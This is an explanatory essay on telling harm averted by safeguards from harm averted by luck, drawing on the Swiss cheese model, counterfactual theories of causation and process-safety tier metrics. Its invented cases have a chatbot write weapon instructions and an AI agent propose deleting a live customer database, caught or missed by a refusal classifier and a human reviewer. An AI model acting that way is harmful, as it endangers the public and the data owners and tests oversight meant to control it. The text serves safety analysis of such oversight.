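# Harm averted by a working safeguard and harm averted by luck: how to classify and learn from events that ended without harm

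## Barriers, demands and near misses

Safety engineers, hospitals and accident investigators keep records of events that could have hurt someone but did not, which they usually call near misses. Some end well because a safeguard worked, and others because of luck, as when a load falls while nobody is standing under it. The damage report is the same either way, but only a working safeguard gives any reason to expect that the next event will also end well. Chemical plants, airlines and hospitals have struggled with this distinction for decades, and the people who run AI systems now face it too. Four invented cases show how it arises with AI systems.

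In the blocked-answer example, a user asks a chatbot how to build a weapon and the chatbot writes usable instructions. A refusal classifier, a separate model that screens the chatbot's inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, stops the reply before the user sees it.

In the refused command, an AI agent (a model that can run commands on a computer for its user) is clearing old files from a company's servers and proposes to delete a database that customers are using. Under the company's human review rule, a person must approve such a command before it runs. The reviewer notices that the database is live and rejects the command.

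In the unused answer case, a user asks for the same weapon instructions and the classifier lets the reply through. The user may or may not read the reply, but never acts on it.

In one case, an agent proposes deleting the live database, a reviewer approves, and the command runs. It deletes nothing because an engineer had moved the database to another server an hour earlier for unrelated reasons.

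All four end without harm. A log that records only damage would have nothing to list for any of them.

### Hazards, barriers and demands

A hazard is anything that can do harm, such as a tank of solvent, a drug, or an agent with permission to delete files. A barrier, or safeguard, is anything people put in place to stop a dangerous sequence of events or limit its harm. In *Human error*, an article for doctors, the British psychologist James Reason (2000) divides barriers by what they depend on. Some are engineered, like alarms and automatic shutdowns; some rely on people, like pilots and anaesthetists; and some are procedures and administrative controls. By that division, the refusal classifier is an engineered barrier. Human review is partly a procedure (the rule that someone must approve the command) and partly a person, who may not be paying attention.

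A demand occurs when the condition a barrier guards against arises and the barrier has to act. A sprinkler can hang from a ceiling for thirty years without a fire, and an inspector learns almost nothing from those years about whether it would put one out. Barriers can also act when there is no demand. If the classifier blocks a harmless question about cleaning a swimming pool, that is a false positive, and it is no evidence that the classifier would stop the weapon instructions.

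Medicine has a concept similar to the demand. The Institute of Medicine's *Patient Safety* (2004), a report by a US advisory body, borrows from the safety researcher Van der Schaaf the idea of a "dangerous situation", a temporary rise in risk that follows some initial failure and has not yet had consequences. A demand is narrower, because it always concerns a particular barrier. One dangerous situation can put demands on several barriers in turn, as when the classifier passes the weapon instructions and a second check, on the user's account, then has to act. Each of the four cases contains a demand on a barrier, either the classifier or the reviewer. The barrier worked in the blocked answer and the refused command, and failed in the unused answer and the deletion that hit nothing.

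### The Swiss cheese model

Most people who work in safety picture a set of barriers as slices of cheese. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, trace the picture to an evening in 1987, when Reason was struggling with a book on human error. In a pub, the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a napkin and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, who headed Australia's air safety investigation bureau, suggested the cheese image in the early 1990s. The simplified drawing in Reason's 2000 article is the version that spread.

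In that article Reason says that every defensive layer would ideally be intact, but real layers have holes which, unlike the holes in cheese, keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one layer does not normally cause a bad outcome, because the next layer stops whatever comes through. An accident happens when the holes in many layers briefly line up and give the hazard a clear path to a victim. Ten years earlier, *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) had argued that disasters arise from many factors, "each one necessary but singly insufficient". *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry on PSNet, the patient safety website of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), gives the example of surgery on the wrong side of the body. The layers of defence include conventions for marking left and right on X-rays, a protocol for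 signing the correct site when surgeon and patient first meet, and a further check of the records and the mark in the operating room. With these layers in place, a mislabelled X-ray alone should not lead to surgery on the wrong knee.

The holes come from active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are slips, mistakes and rule violations by people in direct contact with the system or the patient, and their effects are usually short-lived. Reason's example is Chernobyl, where the operators broke plant procedures and switched off one safety system after another. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers, which need not have been mistakes. These conditions can make errors more likely, through understaffing or fatigue, and can leave lasting weaknesses in the defences, such as alarms that nobody trusts. They may lie dormant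 for years, but an organisation can look for them before anything goes wrong, whereas the exact form of an active failure is often hard to foresee. In the deletion that hit nothing, the reviewer's approval is an active failure. If the company sends that reviewer four hundred commands a day, the workload is a latent condition, and it was also present in the case of the refused command.

The model's main limit is that its slices are drawn as separate, each with its own holes, which encourages readers to multiply the barriers' failure rates as if the failures were independent. If two barriers each fail on one demand in ten and their failures are independent, both fail together on one demand in a hundred. But suppose half of each barrier's failures come from one shared cause, such as a live database mislabelled "old", which misleads both an automatic check and the human reviewer. Each barrier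 still fails on one demand in ten, so its own record looks the same, but the two now fail together on about one demand in nineteen. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several barriers fail at once for one shared reason.

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson made the objection in 2011, writing that "independence of the barriers is assumed", in a passage that Larouzee and Le Coze quote. They reply that critics look only at the 2000 drawing and neglect earlier versions. One version, from 1993, has a separate path by which managers' decisions weaken the barriers directly, without an error by a front-line worker. The 2000 text also covers this point better than its drawing. At Chernobyl one crew opened several holes, and an understaffed hospital is likely to be short of people at every check. Just before he introduces the Swiss cheese model, Reason writes that mishaps are "far from being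 random" and tend to recur in patterns.

This seems a fair defence of Reason, but it is less help to someone using the picture to assess a row of safeguards, because the picture is what spread. For *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, Perneger (2005) showed the drawing, with its labels hidden, to people in health care quality and safety, and analysed the answers of the 85 who claimed to know the model well. Of these, 89 percent agreed that plugging a hole would make the system safer, but only 32 percent agreed that adding a slice would, and only 31 percent recognised an active error as one of the holes. The percentages are rough, because the respondents were volunteers and the questionnaire had not been validated. Perneger also summarises the model as having holes that open and close "at random", which goes further than Reason's article and is exactly the reading that Leveson objects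 to.

The drawing also has no obvious place for some events that end without harm. Its arrow runs from hazards, through the holes, to losses. An arrow that stops at a slice can easily represent the blocked answer or the refused command, but the deletion that hit nothing passes through every slice without causing a loss. An older version, Reason's 1995 model, handles such events better because, as Perneger points out, it clearly separates the accident from the harm to the patient, so an accident can happen without hurting anyone.

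### What "near miss" runs together

Most definitions of near miss do not separate harm averted by a safeguard from harm averted by luck. The simplest are based only on the outcome. OSHwiki, the encyclopedia of the EU's workplace safety agency, defines a near miss as an incident in which no injury or ill health occurs, whatever prevented them. Others mention why no harm occurred, but any reason qualifies. The VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Glossary of Patient Safety Terms*, written for US veterans' hospitals, describes "close calls" as events that caused no injury "either by chance or through timely intervention". The *Article 6 definitions* of NIS2, the European Union's cybersecurity directive, include both an event that "was successfully prevented from materialising" and one that "did not materialise". Under any of these definitions, all four cases could be classified together.

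AHRQ PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019) is inconsistent about whether a near miss must be harm averted by luck. It quotes a definition on which a near miss produced no injury "but only because of chance", but two sentences later it describes the patient as escaping harm "either through early detection or sheer luck". If a nurse scans a wristband, as the ward's procedure requires, and finds that the drug belongs to another patient, early detection has prevented the harm and chance has played no part. The event is therefore a near miss by the later sentence but not by the earlier one. An editorial team at the University of California, Davis, maintains the primer, which carries a notice that it is not AHRQ's official position.

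The glossary on the same website, reproduced by the Betsy Lehman Center, a patient safety agency in Massachusetts, resolves part of the tension. Its definition of "chance" includes a "fortuitous, timely intervention", as when a nurse happens to realise that a doctor has written an order in the wrong patient's chart. It also includes a patient with a penicillin allergy who receives penicillin and has no reaction. The wristband scan still fits neither kind of chance.

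The primer's example is a lucky rescue of this kind. A nurse brings a man's pills to the other patient in his room, who sees that they are not his, does not take them and tells the nurse. AHRQ PSNet adds that a confused or less aware patient might have swallowed them. Nobody had asked the second patient to check the pills, and the hospital did not control who was in that bed. Still, it would be strange to classify the event with the penicillin case, because someone noticed the error and stopped it.

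The Institute of Medicine comes closest to accounting for a person who catches a problem that the official safeguards missed. Its definition of a near miss is as broad as the others, allowing "chance, prevention, or mitigation" as reasons that harm did not occur. But the model it takes from Van der Schaaf separates the official barriers built into a system, such as double-checks and standby equipment, from recovery, an informal and mostly human second line of defence that detects a developing problem and corrects it in time. An investigator who finds a recovery learns about a weakness in the official defences and a strength that no one designed. The model has no separate phase for chance, although the Institute's definition includes it.

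*Close Calls in Cyberspace* (van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real, 2026) classifies cybersecurity near misses differently, by whether a human or a system averted the harm and whether it did so by acting or by failing to act. The passive examples closely resemble the harmless failures above. In one, an employee believes a fraudulent email and means to answer it but forgets, which is similar to the case of the unused answer. In another, attackers get malware into a network but have configured it for software that the victim does not run, much as the delete command ran where the database no longer was. Van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real warn that relying on such outcomes may create "a false sense of security".

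Their axes nevertheless do not separate cases where a safeguard worked from cases where none did. The passive cases include a forgotten email, but also a working barrier, such as an employee who refuses, under pressure, to bypass the rule that a second person must sign off a bank transfer. The active cases include both a security analyst whose job is to watch the network and Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who halted the WannaCry ransomware in 2017. Hutchins noticed that the program kept querying an unregistered web domain and stopped the spread by registering it. This protected organisations that the ransomware had not yet reached, none of which had hired him.

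### Three classes

Three terms distinguish these events by who or what, if anything, stopped them and whether that was the assigned task. In a caught event, a barrier meant to stop the event does so before harm occurs. In an unplanned catch, a person or thing not assigned to stop the event stops it. An uncaught harmless event passes every barrier meant to stop it and still harms no one. The consultancy Human Reliability gives industrial examples of much the same division: an automatic trip stops a tank from overfilling after an operator has ignored the alarm; quick-thinking operators keep a smouldering part of a plant from catching fire although the safeguards have been defeated; and a heavy load drops from scaffolding and only luck prevents a death.

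The blocked answer and the refused command are caught events. The unused answer and the deletion that hit nothing are uncaught harmless events. None of the four is an unplanned catch, but a small change would produce one. Suppose the reviewer approves the deletion, but an engineer from another team happens to see it in the shared log and cancels it before it runs, which saves the database.

Whether a catch counts as a caught event or an unplanned catch depends on whether the person was assigned to check, so the same behaviour can be classified either way. The Institute of Medicine suggests that patients, given the right information, can serve as an extra line of defence, for example by refusing pills that look different. If a hospital tells patients what their tablets look like and asks them to check, a patient who refuses the wrong ones is acting as a barrier, and the refusal is a caught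 event. The barrier is unreliable because many patients are too ill or confused to check. The hospital can rely on the check to the extent that it has arranged for it to happen again.

The class describes the event as a whole, while each barrier's performance is recorded separately. If weapon instructions get past the classifier and the check on the user's account then stops them, the event is classed as caught, but the classifier has still failed on one demand. A log with a single field for the outcome does not record that failure. Classing an event as caught also does not establish whether anyone would otherwise have been harmed, because the user in the blocked answer might have ignored the instructions, as the user in the unused answer did.

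## What it takes for a safeguard to have averted the harm

A log can show that a classifier blocked a reply or that a reviewer rejected a command, but not whether this averted harm, which depends on what would have happened if the reply or command had gone through. Since the 1970s, many philosophers have used statements about what would have happened, called counterfactuals, to explain causation. On this account, one event causes another if the other would not have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001, revised 2024) reports that decades of discussion have cast doubt on any simple version of this account. Simple versions have particular trouble with backups, such as those safety engineers install.

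A safeguard averted harm if a real demand arose, the safeguard acted on it, and harm would otherwise have followed with some probability. The third condition is usually the hardest to establish.

### A real demand

A chemistry student asks a chatbot how to balance the equation for burning ammonia, and a classifier blocks the answer because the question resembles others about explosives. No harm follows, but none would have followed without the block either, since the answer is in school textbooks. A company that counts every block as harm averted will count this one, and by that measure a classifier that blocks everything will score highest.

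The student might instead ask, out of curiosity, for a working method of making a nerve agent. Whether blocking the reply is a false positive then depends on the classifier's purpose. If its designers meant it to keep such methods from everyone, the reply is a real demand on the classifier, and the student's good intentions only make harm less likely. If they meant it to stop people who intend harm, there is no demand. Investigators need a statement of purpose written before the event, because afterwards a team can widen the purpose until a mistaken block looks like a success.

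Some classifiers read only the request and block it before the chatbot replies. Nobody then knows whether the reply would have been dangerous, since the chatbot might have refused on its own. An investigator can resend the request in a closed test with the classifier switched off, but one trial is weak evidence because a chatbot may answer the same request differently each time.

### Acting on the danger

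Suppose the chatbot's server crashes just before it sends the weapon instructions. The user receives nothing, but no barrier has acted. A case in which the classifier blocks the instructions because the reply contains a swear word is harder to judge, because the right barrier acted, but for a reason unrelated to weapons.

David Lewis proposes in *Causation As Influence* that one event influences another if changing whether, when or how the first happens would change whether, when or how the second happens. He compares this to learning how a complicated machine fits together by wiggling one part and seeing what else wiggles. An investigator can do the same by imagining the reply with the swear word but without the instructions. If the classifier would still have blocked it, the dangerous instructions did not influence the block, and a politer reply with the same instructions would have reached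 the user.

The method also helps identify which barrier averted the harm when two act together. In one of Lewis's examples, a major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!" and the soldiers advance. They would have retreated if the major had ordered it, but a different order from the sergeant would have made no difference, so the major's order caused the advance. Similarly, an automatic check and a reviewer may both reject a deletion. If the system follows the reviewer's decision whenever there is one, the reviewer stopped the deletion.

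Sometimes either rejection would have been enough. *Of Humean Bondage* (Hitchcock, 2003) discusses a parallel case in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner and their bullets pierce his heart at the same moment. On Lewis's theory, neither shot alone caused the death, although the two together did. Michael McDermott and others consider this a failing of the theory and want each shot to count as a cause. Without taking sides, an investigator can credit the two barriers together with stopping the command and record that each responded correctly to its own demand.

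### Harm without the safeguard

*Counterfactuals and Causation*, a survey by Collins, Hall and Paul, gives a method for working out what would have happened without an event. We start with the complete state of the world when the event occurred, change only what is needed to remove the event, and let the new state run forward under the actual laws of nature. For the blocked answer, we remove the block so that the reply reaches the user, and leave everything else as it was, including the user's intentions and the check on the user's account.

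The recipe doesn't allow changing the past to fit the supposition. Collins, in *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption*, describes someone who says that if they had jumped out of the window just now, there would have to have been a safety net. A company might similarly argue that without the classifier it would never have let the chatbot discuss chemistry. This may be relevant to whether the classifier was worth installing, but it doesn't help establish what this block achieved.

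An investigator also has to imagine the event "completely and cleanly excised" from history, as Lewis says people do in practice. Lewis points out that the smallest change that prevents a particular event is to replace it with a nearly identical one. A block a tenth of a second later would be such a replacement, and it would have had the same result.

This recipe leaves every backup barrier in place, which makes it hard to say what the barrier in front achieved. In the standard example, which Hitchcock relates from McDermott (1995), a fielder catches a cricket ball that would otherwise have hit a wall with a window behind it. McDermott reports that most people at first deny that the catch prevented the window from breaking, but that an argument can change their minds. With neither the fielder nor the wall, the ball would have hit the window, so together they prevented the break. The ball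 never reached the wall, so the fielder must have prevented it.

John Collins's "Preemptive Prevention" (2000) varies the backup in the example. According to Hitchcock, Collins found people more inclined to credit the catch when a second fielder stands behind the first than when there is a wall. They are even less inclined to credit it if the window is on the moon, because gravity would have kept the ball from reaching it. Collins concludes that the judgement depends on which possibilities people consider too far-fetched to count. It is easier to imagine both fielders missing than a ball getting past a solid wall.

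Lewis adopts this explanation and defends both answers. People who keep in mind that the ball might have flown over the wall can say that the fielder saved the window, and people who ignore that possibility can say the window was safe anyway. Hitchcock replies to McDermott that we have no more reason to trust an intuition produced by one way of asking than one produced by another.

The philosopher Ned Hall is more willing to credit the barrier that acted. In his example, as Lewis reports it, two fighters escort a bomber. The first pilot shoots down an enemy interceptor, which the second would have shot down if the first had failed. Hall argues that if the first fighter had been the only escort, its pilot's action would clearly have been a cause of the successful bombing, and that adding a second fighter that does nothing cannot change this. Lewis thinks this view is defensible, but only for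 someone who takes seriously the possibility that the interceptor might have evaded both fighters. Such a person should not say that the bombing would have gone ahead without the first pilot, only that it "might or might not" have.

### A classifier in front of a reviewer

Suppose that the company from the refused command adds a classifier that screens an agent's commands before the human reviewer sees them. The classifier blocks a command to delete the live database, so the reviewer never has to decide. Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, shows how to write such cases as equations. In his example an assassin poisons someone's coffee while a second assassin stands ready to do it if the first does not. For the database, let C be 1 if the classifier blocks the command, R be 1 if the reviewer rejects it, and L be 1 if the company loses the data,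 with each being 0 otherwise:

C = 1

R = 1 − C

L = (1 − C) × (1 − R)

Replacing the first equation with C = 0 and keeping the other two shows what would have happened without the block. Then R = 1 and L = 0, because the reviewer rejects the command, so the classifier made no difference to whether the data survived. Setting both C and R to 0 gives L = 1, which illustrates McDermott's point that the two barriers together prevented the loss. The simple test has the same problem with the poisoned coffee, where the victim would have died anyway but Hitchcock still judges that the first assassin caused the death.

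In these equations the reviewer is as dependable as the wall, but a real reviewer is more like the second fielder. Suppose the reviewer would have approved this command one time in ten, and the company's backup of the data works one time in ten. Without the classifier, the probability of losing the data is then 0.1 × 0.9, or 9 percent. Without the classifier or the reviewer, it is 90 percent. Both figures are useful because the first measures what the classifier added on this occasion and the second measures what the classifier and the reviewer achieved together.

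The reviewer's failure rate has to be the rate for this command in these circumstances. If someone had mislabelled the live database "old", and the reviewer would therefore have approved its deletion six times in ten, the probability of loss without the classifier rises to 54 percent. If a permission setting also denied the agent's account any right to delete the database, the classifier averted almost nothing on this occasion, although it still responded correctly to a real demand. The same is true of a reviewer who rejects the deletion after the engineer has already moved the database.

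Wolff et al. (2010) describe Cheng and Novick's psychological model, in which people infer that one thing causes another when the effect is more probable with it than without it. A safeguard makes harm less probable, and the size of that reduction measures what it averted. Philosophers disagree about how to describe a single case. In an example from Hitchcock's 2003 article, an atom has a 1 percent chance of decaying, a neutron raises that chance to 99 percent, and the atom decays. Many philosophers say that the neutron caused the decay. Others say that it caused only the 99 percent chance, and others that the decay may still have been spontaneous.

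The safest wording for an incident log is that the classifier removed a 9 percent risk of losing the data. A hundred such blocks would save about nine databases, but nobody could identify which ones.

A block can also postpone harm. Hitchcock describes a forest where heavy rain in April keeps lightning from starting a fire in May, but the forest dries out and burns in June. Likewise, a user whose request the classifier blocks today may reword it and get the instructions tomorrow. An estimate of averted harm therefore needs a stated period, such as a day or a year.

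### What counts as luck

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups accounts of luck by whether they rely on probability, nearby possibilities or lack of control, and some accounts combine these. These accounts classify the two uncaught harmless events differently.

Lack of control alone does not distinguish a narrow escape from something that was always going to be fine. *Getting Moral Luck Right* (2014) reports that writers on moral luck have traditionally treated luck as lack of control, as when people receive more or less blame for outcomes largely out of their hands. By this standard both events ended well by luck, at least for the company. Once the classifier had let the weapon instructions through, the company could not control what the user did with them. The reviewer who approved the deletion had no control over where the engineer had put the database. But the same standard would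 wrongly count the sunrise as luck, because the company does not control that either.

On a probabilistic account, a lucky event is one that was unlikely. If only one in a thousand people who obtain such instructions would ever try to use them, the unused answer was 99.9 percent likely to end harmlessly. That ending was hardly lucky, even though the company did nothing to bring it about. Whether the deletion ended harmlessly by luck depends on when one calculates the probability. By the time the command ran, the engineer had already moved the database, so there was no chance of losing it. But suppose that the agent was equally likely to run the command at any time between nine and five, and that the engineer moved the database at two. At nine that morning, there was a five in eight chance that the command would reach the live database.

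Duncan Pritchard's *The modal account of luck* defends an account based on nearby possibilities, meaning ways things could have gone that differ only slightly from how they did go. *What's Wrong with Modal Conceptions of Luck and Risk* quotes the 2005 version, in which an event is lucky if it did happen but fails to happen across a wide range of the closest possibilities that share its relevant initial conditions. The harmless outcome of the deletion fits this definition well, because the data would have been lost if the agent had run the command two hours earlier. Whether the unused answer fits depends on the user. Much would have to change for an idly curious user to cause harm, but if the user had bought the materials and a phone call interrupted the work, a small change would have been enough, however rare such users are.

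The main difficulty is deciding which initial conditions to hold fixed across the nearby possibilities. *On luck and modality* argues that whether an event is lucky, and how lucky it is, depends on this choice, and that reasonable people often disagree about it. No nearby possibility contains a loss if the database's new location is fixed, but many do if the timing of the move can vary by a few hours. *The modal account of luck revisited* (2017) makes a different objection, that luck depends on all possible worlds and not only the nearest. This matters for safeguards because an unlikely route to a very large loss can still be worth guarding against.

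An investigator can hold fixed whatever the organisation had arranged as protection, along with the circumstances that made the event dangerous, and let everything else vary as it ordinarily does. Harm was averted by luck to the extent that its absence depended on things that nobody had arranged as protection and that could easily have been different. By this rule, the deletion that hit nothing ended well largely by luck, since the engineer had moved the database for reasons other than protecting it. The unused answer usually ends without harm because few people act on such instructions. Investigators should record this as a low probability of harm, since it is neither a safeguard nor a narrow escape.

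### Luck within a catch

The same rule applies to events that a safeguard caught. Suppose two reviewers each reject a command to delete a live database. The first reads every command and would reject a dangerous one nine times in ten. The second gets four hundred commands a day, approves nearly all of them without reading, and would reject a dangerous one only one time in twenty. The second reviewer notices the database's name because a slammed door makes them look up at the right moment.

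Both catches meet the counterfactual test equally well, because in each case there was a real demand, the reviewer acted on it, and without the rejection there was a 90 percent chance of losing the data. They differ in how probable the rejection was. The risk of loss was 0.1 × 0.9, or 9 percent, before the careful reviewer decided, and 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86 percent, before the distracted reviewer looked up. The company arranged for a reviewer but not for the slammed door, so the second catch was due partly to the safeguard but mostly to luck.

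Whether a safeguard or luck averted the harm is a matter of degree, even when a barrier has plainly worked. A reviewer with a high approval rate is not necessarily careless, because nearly all of an agent's commands may be safe. The relevant measure is the share of dangerous commands the reviewer rejects, which a company can estimate by slipping harmless test commands that look dangerous into the queue.

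### Questions for an investigator

These arguments reduce to four questions that an investigator can answer for any event that ended without harm.

1. Which barrier acted, if any, and would it have acted without the danger? If it would, the match was a coincidence. If it responded to the danger, the investigator should also ask how often it does so under the same conditions.
2. What had its designers meant it to stop, and was that condition present? If it was absent, the block was a false positive. If something stopped the event without having been assigned to, it was an unplanned catch.
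3. What stood behind it? The list should include any later barrier, with how often it would fail in these circumstances, and leave out lucky circumstances.
4. How probable was harm without it, over a stated period, and how bad could the harm have been?

With the invented figures used so far, three of the four cases come out like this:

| Event | Barrier that acted | Condition it was for | What stood behind it | Probability of harm without it |
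|---|---|---|---|---|
| The blocked answer | Refusal classifier | Weapon instructions; present | A check on the user's account | Below 1 in 1,000, but possibly many deaths |
| The refused command | Human reviewer | Destructive commands; present | A copy of the data that works one time in ten | 90 percent |
| The deletion that hit nothing | None; the reviewer approved | Destructive commands; present | The same copy | About 56 percent, judged from nine that morning |

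The last row has no barrier to remove, so its probability is the risk that remained after the reviewer approved the command. This is the 5/8 chance that the database was still there multiplied by the 9/10 chance that the copy would fail.

The probability of harm will usually be the least certain entry, so a range reflects that uncertainty better than a single figure. Even a range as wide as 5 to 60 percent distinguishes a dangerous command from the chemistry student's question, for which the probability of harm was close to zero.

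## How the process industries count demands on safety systems

A refinery has so many events that end without harm that it needs to count them as well as study individual ones in detail. The oil and chemical industries have agreed on rules for counting them. The American Petroleum Institute's *Recommended Practice 754*, whose third edition appeared in August 2021, sorts measures of process safety into four tiers. The first edition followed the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, after which two inquiries called for better measures. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body within the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, uses the same tiers in its *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022), which works through many examples.

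### The four tiers

Tiers 1 and 2 cover losses of primary containment, meaning unplanned or uncontrolled releases of material from the tank, pipe or vessel meant to hold it. A release belongs in Tier 1 if it kills someone, injures a worker badly enough to miss a day or more of work, puts a member of the public in hospital, makes officials evacuate the neighbourhood, or causes a fire or explosion costing the company at least $100,000. Tier 2 covers releases that cause less serious injuries or fires costing between $2,500 and $100,000.

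A release can also qualify by size alone, even if it hurts nobody. Outdoors, the Tier 1 threshold is 5 kg for the most toxic gases, 500 kg for flammable gases and 1,000 kg for petrol, and the Tier 2 thresholds are a tenth of these. The thresholds apply to the amount that escapes in the worst single hour. In one of CCPS's examples, ten barrels of petrol leak from a pipe. The leak is in neither tier if it takes two weeks, in Tier 2 if it runs steadily for an hour and a half, and in Tier 1 if eight of the barrels escape in the first hour.

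Tier 3 covers challenges to safety systems, which are events that moved towards a serious release but stopped short of one. Tier 4 measures operating discipline and management systems, for example by the share of safety-critical inspections that the plant finished on time. A plant can collect Tier 4 figures in a month when nothing goes wrong.

### What goes into Tier 3

CCPS defines a near miss as broadly as hospitals do, but for process safety it adds a list of things a plant can count. The main ones fall into four groups.

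One group is excursions beyond safe operating limits. A plant sets a range for each important pressure, temperature and level, and an excursion happens when the process leaves that range, whether or not any safeguard then acts.

Another is an inspection or test result outside acceptable limits, such as a finding that a vessel wall has corroded too thin. CCPS counts one event per vessel, however many thin spots the inspector finds. Thin spots in a pipe circuit also count as one event if they are on the same line, in the same material and in the same service.

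The third group consists of releases too small for Tier 2. It could include the two-week petrol leak, and also air leaking into a column that runs under vacuum, because containment can fail by letting material in as well as out.

The last group is demands on any of three types of safety system. A safety instrumented system uses sensors and automatic valves, separate from the ordinary controls, to shut a process down when a reading passes a set limit. A mechanical shutdown system, or mechanical trip, does a similar job mechanically. A pressure relief device is a valve or disc that opens to let material out before the pressure bursts the vessel.

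### What counts as one demand

A demand on a safety system counts whether or not the system responds. CCPS separates demands where the system worked from demands where some part of it failed but the event stayed below the thresholds for the higher tiers. Unlike most definitions of a near miss, this division records how the safety system performed.

CCPS leaves out mechanical trips that protect equipment but have no role in preventing a release. It counts the others only when they receive a "valid signal", so a trip caused by an electrical fault would not be a demand. Its wording for instrumented systems is looser. It refers to activation when the system detects a reading outside the acceptable range, which a broken sensor can produce. A plant that wants to know how often its process gets out of control should list false trips separately.

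Tests are also separate from demands. CCPS counts a relief valve that fails on the test bench as a near miss found through maintenance, and its examples do not include a valve that passes. A plant chooses when to test, so the number of tests does not measure how often the process has needed the valve. The results are still evidence about whether the valve would open.

CCPS has another entry for a safeguard that someone had disabled, such as an interlock (an automatic shutdown device) that was bypassed during a process upset. When judging the safeguard, it makes sense to count this as a failed demand, because the condition the interlock was meant to respond to arose and the interlock did nothing. If a plant records the event only under maintenance, the interlock will look more dependable than it is.

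The hardest part of counting demands is deciding where one ends and the next begins. The same problem arises when a chatbot user sends the same blocked request ten times. For the related problem of counting releases, CCPS counts one release when several relief valves open as a staged system, but counts valves on separate vessels separately. If a temporary seal on a leaking flange fails a few days later, it counts a second release because the first had ended. A plant could apply the same reasoning to demands, counting a new one on a safeguard only after the process has returned to normal and gone wrong again. If a trip fails and a relief valve then opens, that is one demand on each.

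### When a relief discharge moves up a tier

A relief valve protects a vessel by letting out some of the contents, so a discharge is both a safeguard working and a release. The American Petroleum Institute's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022) treats every such discharge as a loss of containment and classifies it by its consequences.

Under the rules that CCPS sets out, a relief discharge moves up to Tier 1 or Tier 2 if the amount released in an hour reaches the threshold for that tier and at least one of four consequences follows:

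- liquid falls to the ground;
- the discharge reaches a potentially unsafe location;
- people on the site have to evacuate or take shelter, other than as a precaution;
- the authorities protect the public, for instance by closing a road, even as a precaution.

A large discharge that disperses safely therefore remains in Tier 3.

Under CCPS's definition, a location is unsafe if the discharge could endanger personnel there, "whether present or not", for example because a flammable mixture forms at ground level. An event therefore does not stay in Tier 3 just because a walkway happened to be empty. The definition excludes places where the company restricts access by authorisation, or by hard barriers and warning signs, so, as in the earlier test for luck, the absence of people counts in the company's favour only if the company arranged it.

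### A tank that overfills

In one of CCPS's examples, a faulty gauge lets a tank overfill with a flammable liquid similar to petrol. About 7,000 kg flows within minutes into the dike, the walled area around the tank that holds spills. If the tank also has a high-level trip, an instrumented system that closes the inlet valve when the liquid reaches a set height, the event can end in several ways.

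| What happens | Tier | Performance of the trip | Class of event |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trip closes the valve | 3 | Worked on one demand | Caught event |
| The trip fails, and an operator notices and stops the pump before the tank overflows | 3 | Failed on one demand | Caught event if watching the level was the operator's task, otherwise an unplanned catch |
| The trip fails, 7,000 kg overflows and the vapour does not ignite | 1 | Failed on one demand | Uncaught harmless event, if only chance prevented ignition |

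The first two endings have the same tier, so the plant has to record separately whether the trip worked and, if it failed, what stopped the event. If the level also passed a safe operating limit in either ending, the event appears under two Tier 3 indicators, and adding them together would count it twice.

The third ending is a Tier 1 event because the spill is seven times the threshold, even though nobody was hurt and the dike held the liquid. The dike does reduce the severity points that the company assigns to the event, because these are based on the amount that escapes the dike, including any vapour. But neither the tier nor the points depend on why the vapour did not ignite. The plant may have kept engines and sparking equipment away from the tank, which is a barrier, or the wind may have carried the vapour away from a running truck, which is luck.

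If the vapour had ignited, the event could have been in a lower tier. When a release burns, CCPS uses the cost of the damage instead of the amount released, because it says the damage represents the release's "full potential for harm". A fire that burned the same 7,000 kg, hurt nobody and did $60,000 of damage would be a Tier 2 event. CCPS's reasoning is hard to accept, because the damage depends on what is nearby. In another of its examples, a jet of burning material does little damage to the process equipment but destroys a crane parked beside it. The crane costs $350,000 to replace, which makes the event Tier 1. If the crane had been parked elsewhere, the same leak would have been in a lower tier.

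A plant can also underestimate how often its trip fails if it looks only at Tier 3. Suppose the trip faces twenty demands and works on eighteen. In one of the two failures an operator stops the pump in time, and in the other the tank overflows. Tier 3 then contains nineteen demands and one failure, a failure rate of about 5 percent, because the overflow is counted in Tier 1. The actual rate over the twenty demands is 10 percent. To calculate it, the plant has to include the demands from every tier.

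### Why a plant logs a trip that worked

According to CCPS, a trip that worked is worth logging because its activation points to a weakness or failure in one of the layers of protection. The high-level trip should not normally have to act, because the ordinary controls should stop the filling first. When it does act, the controls have failed, an operator has made a mistake, or the tank is being used in a way its designers did not expect.

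There is also a quantitative reason. The designers of a trip have to assume how often the plant will need it. Suppose they assumed that the tank would reach the trip point once in ten years, and they chose a trip that fails on one demand in a hundred. The expected rate of overflow is then 0.1 × 0.01 per year, or one overflow in a thousand years. In the first five years of operation the trip acts five times and works every time. If one demand a year is the true rate, the expected rate of overflow is one in a hundred years, ten times what the designers intended, although the trip is exactly as reliable as they assumed. A log of spills would show five perfect years. (Whether five demands are enough to establish the higher rate is a statistical question.)

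IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, requires plants to compare the actual demand rate with the one assumed in the risk assessment. If the rate is higher, the plant can repair the controls that keep failing or install a better trip. Sometimes the rate is higher because operators have started using the trip as the normal way to stop filling, which leaves one barrier where the design had two.

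### The releases before Texas City

The US Chemical Safety Board's 2007 report on Texas City shows what can happen when a plant does not follow up events like these. One unit at the refinery sent its relief discharges to a blowdown drum, a vessel meant to collect liquid, with a stack that vented vapour into the air instead of to a flare. On 23 March 2005, operators overfilled a distillation tower while starting the unit up, and its relief valves opened. The drum received more liquid than it could hold, and the excess shot out of the top of the stack. The resulting vapour cloud exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

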